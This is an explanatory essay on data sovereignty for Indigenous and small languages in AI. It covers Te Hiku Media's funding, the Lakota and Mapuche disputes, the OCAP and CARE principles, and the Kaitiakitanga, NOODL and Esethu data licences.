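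Marivate surveys published work and doesn't count annotators, and his evidence is mostly African, but the other projects fit his account. At Te Hiku, two or three language specialists review each new model, and a senior expert checks every transcript. Karya's team translated few recipes, partly because many contributors spoke only their own language.

Marivate describes much of this work as underpaid, which may explain some of the shortage but can't explain all of it. Tattle paid ten times the usual rate and still had fewer contributors than it had planned, although it was looking for people with unusual experience.

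Developers have tried to economise on speakers' time. Large volunteer campaigns spread the work, but people drop out, and those who join are often emigrants or city dwellers with good internet connections. AI judges are cheap, but they know least about the languages that most need judging. A third method, item response theory, picks the test sentences that reveal most. It estimates the chance that a system gets a sentence right as

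P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the sentence's difficulty and a is how sharply the sentence separates strong systems from weak ones. Suppose that two systems have abilities of 1 and 0. On a sentence with a = 2 and b = 0.5, their chances are 73% and 27%, so a speaker who marks it learns a lot. If b = −4, both are almost certain to be right, and marking the sentence wastes her time. But somebody first has to mark enough sentences to estimate a and b, which is exactly what the smallest languages lack.

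### Who pays when the grant ends

Te Hiku is independent of technology companies largely because the New Zealand state has paid for its work. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* says the government's Ka Hao Fund paid for the first speech project. Research Professional News' *Strategic Science Investment Fund provides four projects with up to $13m each* reports an award for Te Hiku's language platform, and RNZ says this funding lasts seven years from 2020. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, put total funding at $15 million. Few communities of comparable size have a government willing to spend that much on their language.

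The science grant ends in about 2027. Te Māngai Pāho, which funds Māori broadcasting, offers Te Hiku's news service up to $850,000 for journalism, which helps the speech work only by adding recordings. Te Māngai Pāho (2026) welcomed $48 million over four years in that year's budget but said that funding pressures remained.

The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan and his colleagues built what the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* calls the first AI-generated voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Keegan does not want to release it publicly and is discussing guardianship with the three tribes to which its speaker belongs. According to Telkom University's article, a Wellington company donated hosting and computing power for one year, after which the guardians will need to find funding as well as set rules.

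Marivate suggests funding projects through endowments like those of open-source software foundations, finance from development banks, and a share of the revenue when companies use a community's data. His group has received gifts from NVIDIA, Google.org, OpenAI and Meta. Revenue sharing would suit Karya, which already sells data work, better than communities that want to keep companies out. It would also be awkward for Te Hiku, because RNZ's condition that nobody may profit from its recordings rules out selling access to them.

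## Licences, principles and laws for community data

Te Hiku can refuse a company's request for its recordings, but it could not stop OpenAI from copying Māori speech off the web. Communities that want more control have turned to declarations, codes for researchers and new kinds of licence. These rules set out what a community may demand, but their wording is not evidence that anyone complies, and the newest licences have hardly any record of use.

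### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright gives rights in particular works, such as a book or a recording, to whoever made them. Nobody can hold copyright in a word or a language's grammar. If a linguist records an elder telling a traditional story, the rights in the recording usually go to the linguist or the institution that arranged it. The elder may have rights in her own performance, but contributors often sign these away. The people who passed the story down usually have no rights, because copyright requires an identifiable author and expires some decades after that author's death.

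In the United States, a non-profit called the Lakota Language Consortium spent years recording Lakota elders to make a dictionary and textbooks. NBC News reported in 2022 that Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher whose grandmother was one of those elders, asked for copies and learned that the consortium held the copyright. He objected to outsiders selling his people's language back to them. The council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe voted in 2021 to banish the consortium from its reservation.

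The consortium owns its books and recordings but not the Lakota language, so anyone may legally compile a rival dictionary. But a rival would have to record the elders again, which is impossible once they have died. The council governs the reservation, so it could banish the consortium, but copyright gave it no say over the recordings.

The Mapuche of Chile had even less legal basis for a claim, because nobody had taken recordings from them. In 2006 Microsoft worked with the Chilean government to release a version of Windows in Mapudungun, their language. Reuters reported in November that Mapuche leaders had written to Bill Gates accusing the company of "intellectual piracy" and had gone to court. They argued that Microsoft had needed their people's permission. Microsoft said it wanted to help the Mapuche join the digital age. The case does not seem to have produced a ruling against the company.

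A right to forbid the use of a language would be dangerous, because whoever held it could also silence a Mapuche poet or schoolteacher. Mapuche leaders had a better argument when they complained that nobody had consulted them. Mapudungun has several competing spelling systems, so a company that puts one of them on school computers takes sides in a dispute among the language's speakers.

Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, began designing licences for traditional knowledge in 2008, modelled on Creative Commons. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* explains that its partners' most urgent concern turned out to be material whose copyright they did not hold, and which they therefore could not license. So the organisation also developed labels, which communities attach to items in other people's collections to state how they want visitors to treat them. The Passamaquoddy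 have labelled the 1890 wax cylinders, which the Library of Congress holds. The labels have no legal force, as Kukutai (2024) acknowledges in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, so they help only with institutions that choose to respect them.

### Principles that claim more than copyright gives

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, gives rights to whole peoples. Article 31 covers their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in them. Under the same article, states should take effective measures to protect this right. A claim to recorded stories fits Article 31 well. The Mapuche claim fits less neatly because Article 13 covers languages, and it gives peoples the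 right to use their languages and pass them on, but not to stop others from using them.

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, though all four later endorsed it. The declaration does not bind courts by itself. Most privacy laws protect individuals, so they give a people no standing to object to how others use data about the group.

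OCAP is a more practical set of principles, which First Nations in Canada drew up in 1998 while planning their own health survey. The First Nations Information Governance Centre now holds the trademark. The letters stand for four claims:

- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their own.
- **Control:** it may direct every stage of research about it, from the choice of question to the storage of the results.
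- **Access:** its members can get at data about themselves wherever someone else keeps it.
- **Possession:** it physically holds the data.

The Lakota dispute shows why possession matters. A tribe that has the tapes can play them, while one with only a legal right of access might have to ask, wait and perhaps sue. Possession is also the most expensive claim to fulfil, because somebody has to pay for servers and staff.

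The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under "responsibility", researchers should explain how their use of data supports the people it comes from and their languages. The alliance wrote CARE to complement the FAIR principles of 2016, which are meant to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

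FAIR and CARE contradict each other less directly than people sometimes suggest. In FAIR, "accessible" means that users can tell how to get the data and on what conditions, so a locked archive can qualify. But the two sets of principles have conflicting purposes. FAIR aims to let strangers reuse data, including in ways its makers never imagined, while CARE is concerned with who agreed to those uses. Even making data findable can be a problem, because some communities would not want outsiders to know that a ceremonial recording exists. Interoperability can be a problem too, because it requires shared vocabularies, which have often been based on English categories.

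*Mafoko* (2025), a collection of technical terms in South African languages, combines the FAIR data principles with a licence that protects local control.

### Three licences

*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) describes a licence as permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A licence's force therefore depends on another right, which may come from copyright, a contract, confidentiality or a technical lock. Three recent licences use these sources in different ways.

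Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, whose name comes from the Māori word for a guardian. Kukutai reports that outsiders who want to use Te Hiku's speech tools must sign a binding agreement not to use them for surveillance or tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* adds that people who send in their own recordings for processing remain the guardians of those recordings and may choose to let Te Hiku learn from the recordings.

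The licence requires good conduct rather than payment. It bans building datasets, as does Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku's transcription tool. Under this ban, a company may not run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the tool and train a rival on the transcripts. The phrase "anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty" is vague, so users depend on Te Hiku's judgement. Other groups need Te Hiku's approval even to reuse the licence's wording.

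NOODL, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, came out in 2024. Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, lawyers in South Africa and Kenya, led the drafting. Like some Creative Commons licences, it requires users to credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. People in developing countries can use the data for free, but everyone else must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owners choose, such as money, computing power, training or a share in the work. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from the Kenyan research centre that helped to write the licence, explains that someone who breaks the terms loses all rights but regains them by fixing the breach within 30 days.

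Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, reviewed the NOODL licence for the Mozilla Foundation, whose data projects supported the licence's development, but still identifies several weaknesses. Under NOODL, a developing country is any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, which in April 2026 included China. A large Chinese AI company therefore does not have to offer a benefit, while a Māori volunteer in New Zealand would. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, Chinese companies would still have five years to comply.

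The commercial terms are also unclear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data, but only outside those countries. Taken literally, this means a Kenyan start-up could not sell a speech app in Dholuo to the Kenyans who speak it. But Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up would need to know which reading a court would accept before hiring anyone.

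The South African company Lelapa AI thought NOODL drew its line in the wrong place, because developing countries also differ in power. Its own licence, Esethu, distinguishes between African companies and all others. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under an ordinary Creative Commons licence. Companies need a separate agreement for commercial use and must pay a fee unless they are African. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if Africans are its largest shareholders. A large foreign company's Kenyan subsidiary might pass the first of these tests.

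The contract behind Esethu says that all proceeds must go towards producing more data in the language. Speakers therefore gain through paid recording work and better tools, not through a dividend. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand a 10-hour dataset to 893 hours in a year. They start from monthly income equal to 1% of the original production cost, growing by 20% each quarter. But on those terms the year's income comes to only about 16% of that cost:

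3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%) ≈ 16%

At the original cost per hour, this would pay for less than two more hours. The projection must depend on other assumptions, such as much cheaper recording or far more customers.

| | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People who sign and whose aims fit Māori customs | Anyone, but users in high-income countries must first agree a benefit | Anyone for research; companies by separate agreement |
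| Main conditions | No surveillance, no building of Māori datasets | Credit; share adaptations on the same terms | Credit; share adaptations on the same terms; no commercial use without the agreement |
| What flows back | No set payment | Money, computing power, training or joint work | Fees from non-African companies, spent on new data |
| Who can enforce it | Te Hiku, which can also cut off access | The dataset's owners | The dataset's producers |

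### Adoption and enforcement

All three licences have few users. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government digital lab made Kaitiakitanga the default licence for cultural content it helps to produce, with Te Hiku's permission. Tarkowski counts one dataset under NOODL, a collection of Dholuo speech from Maseno University in Kenya, but *Mafoko* also uses the licence. Esethu's makers released their licence with a dataset of eight people reading isiXhosa aloud.

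The Kenyan case is the best evidence that speakers want such terms. The team explained licensing to people who had helped to create the data, and these contributors chose NOODL in workshops, though organisers who favour a licence may influence what participants choose. Okorie found in her own workshops that many African language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them.

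There seems to be no public record of a breach of any of these licences, or of a lawsuit over one. This could mean that users comply, that there are too few of them for problems to arise, or that nobody can see what goes into companies' training data. *Mafoko* is available on public sites such as GitHub, where visitors do not have to state their country. A company could copy it, and *Mafoko*'s owners would probably never find out.

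Te Hiku is better placed because its tools run on its own servers. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't bind a company that scrapes Māori radio programmes from the web. According to a 2024 report cited in B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*, New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's database. Enforcing a licence would also normally depend on the New Zealand courts, even though for many Māori, data sovereignty means holding outsiders to Māori law, as *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) explains.

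It is also unsettled whether a model trained on a dataset counts as an adaptation under the clauses on sharing adaptations. If it does not, a company could train a model on NOODL data, follow the terms for the data itself and keep the model private.

### Open or restricted

Supporters of open data want anyone to be able to use it for any purpose, which saves researchers from negotiating with each owner. Okorie and Omino answer with a story that combines conversations they had between 2019 and 2024. In the story, four African researchers and their colleagues build datasets for 20 languages, and their funder releases the data without conditions. A global company uses it to make a translation tool that is too expensive for the schools and start-ups that contributed.

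The story shows how identical terms can produce unequal results, but not how often this happens. It also leaves a gap in the argument, since the start-up lost because it had no computers and little money, and restricting the data would not have provided either. NOODL addresses this by letting foreign users provide computing power in return for the data, but that only works if a foreign user wants the data and agrees to the terms.

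NOODL's drafters also cite a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law must take account of how much harder it is for blind people to get books they can read. They conclude that fairness can require different terms for different users. That principle is sound, but NOODL uses it to restrict advantaged users rather than to give disadvantaged people more access, as the court did, so it must also assume that advantaged users' access does harm.

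The strongest argument against restriction is that it may leave a language out. A company adding 200 languages to a product will not want to negotiate separately for each one, and a small language may be worth less to it than the legal fees. The company may choose an easier language, or scrape whatever text it can find and produce a worse tool. Share-alike terms can also make datasets hard to combine. A developer who merged NOODL data with Esethu data would have to release the result under both licences, which appear to be incompatible.

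A licence with conditions can also increase sharing, because the alternative is sometimes no release at all. Rajab and colleagues describe a project in Namibia that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, with English translations. The team could not release the sentences because it had no licence that would benefit the people who created them.

Funders often set the terms for releasing data before anyone asks the community. Many require grant-holders to release their data without conditions, according to Okorie, who would like them to allow more choice. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, warns that standard licences can undermine community ownership, but its makers released it under a standard open licence.

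Esethu seems to be the better compromise of the two African licences because researchers everywhere can use its data without negotiating. All companies must ask first, but only non-African ones pay. Neither licence suits sacred or private recordings that a community may not want anyone to copy. For those, the sensible choice is Te Hiku's approach of keeping the recordings within the community and offering tools instead.

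### Copyright exceptions for AI training

All these licences offer less protection if the law lets developers copy without permission. The Creative Commons licence within Esethu, for example, does not apply where the law already allows a use. Japan and the European Union already allow copying for data analysis, though in the EU owners can opt out of commercial uses. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in separate cases that training AI on books could be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

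Other governments have been more cautious. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* (2025) reports that the Australian government announced in October 2025 that it would not pursue a broad copyright exception for text and data mining. New Zealand was reviewing its copyright law in 2026. Sims's *Copyright law review targets AI 'trained' on creative works* (2026) reports that the responsible ministry agreed with the Australian and British governments that developers should not use creators' work without fair compensation.

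Strong copyright would help Māori novelists, some of whose books were among the millions that Meta allegedly took from pirate libraries, but it would do little for traditional knowledge. The Spinoff's *What happens to taonga Māori in the age of AI?* (2025) says that current intellectual property systems do not protect *taonga*, the treasures over which the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority. Publishers may gain or lose money depending on whether a country adopts a copyright exception or a strict law, but the speakers of a language can be left in much the same position either way.

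### National rules and Indigenous institutions

New Zealand has guidance on Māori data but no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights. data.govt.nz's *Māori data and AI guidance for business* warns that developers who lack Māori expertise may overlook risks and make paternalistic decisions. Tribal leaders have also published an AI framework. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reports that anyone may use it, including government agencies. One author of the framework said that people had provided data without giving permission for its use in AI.

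Māori groups are also working towards what OCAP calls possession. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports on a network, run by a tribal data organisation independently of the government, where Māori organisations can store their data. This protects the data even if the law never changes, unless they have already put it online.

The 575 federally recognised tribes in the United States have a further advantage because they are governments. Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute told investors in November 2026 that tribal sovereignty extends to data, models, contracts and data centres, according to Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*. A tribe can require a data agreement before granting access to its land or members. The roughly five million Dholuo speakers have no government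 of their own, so national rules that kept Kenyan data in Kenya would strengthen the Kenyan state without necessarily giving them a say.

### Data commons

Some people hope a data commons can avoid the choice between open and closed data. In a commons, a community sets the terms for access and manages the data over time. Unlike a licence, a commons needs an institution that can answer requests, check on users and change the rules. Tarkowski thinks NOODL, although it is a licence, also needs such an institution to work.

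In September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre in New York, held a meeting on Indigenous data commons during the UN General Assembly. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises the conclusions that UNESCO published in October. Participants called for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of design, rather than only have their languages included. The meeting produced no binding rules. The GovLab is running a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects.

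AIthropology Lab notes that a technology company, Microsoft, was among the meeting's conveners, alongside the communities that should be setting the terms. This is at least a change from 2006, when Mapuche leaders had to write to Bill Gates to be heard. But six months of mentoring will not pay for servers or fluent staff, and UNESCO itself says that Indigenous-led projects need sustained support.
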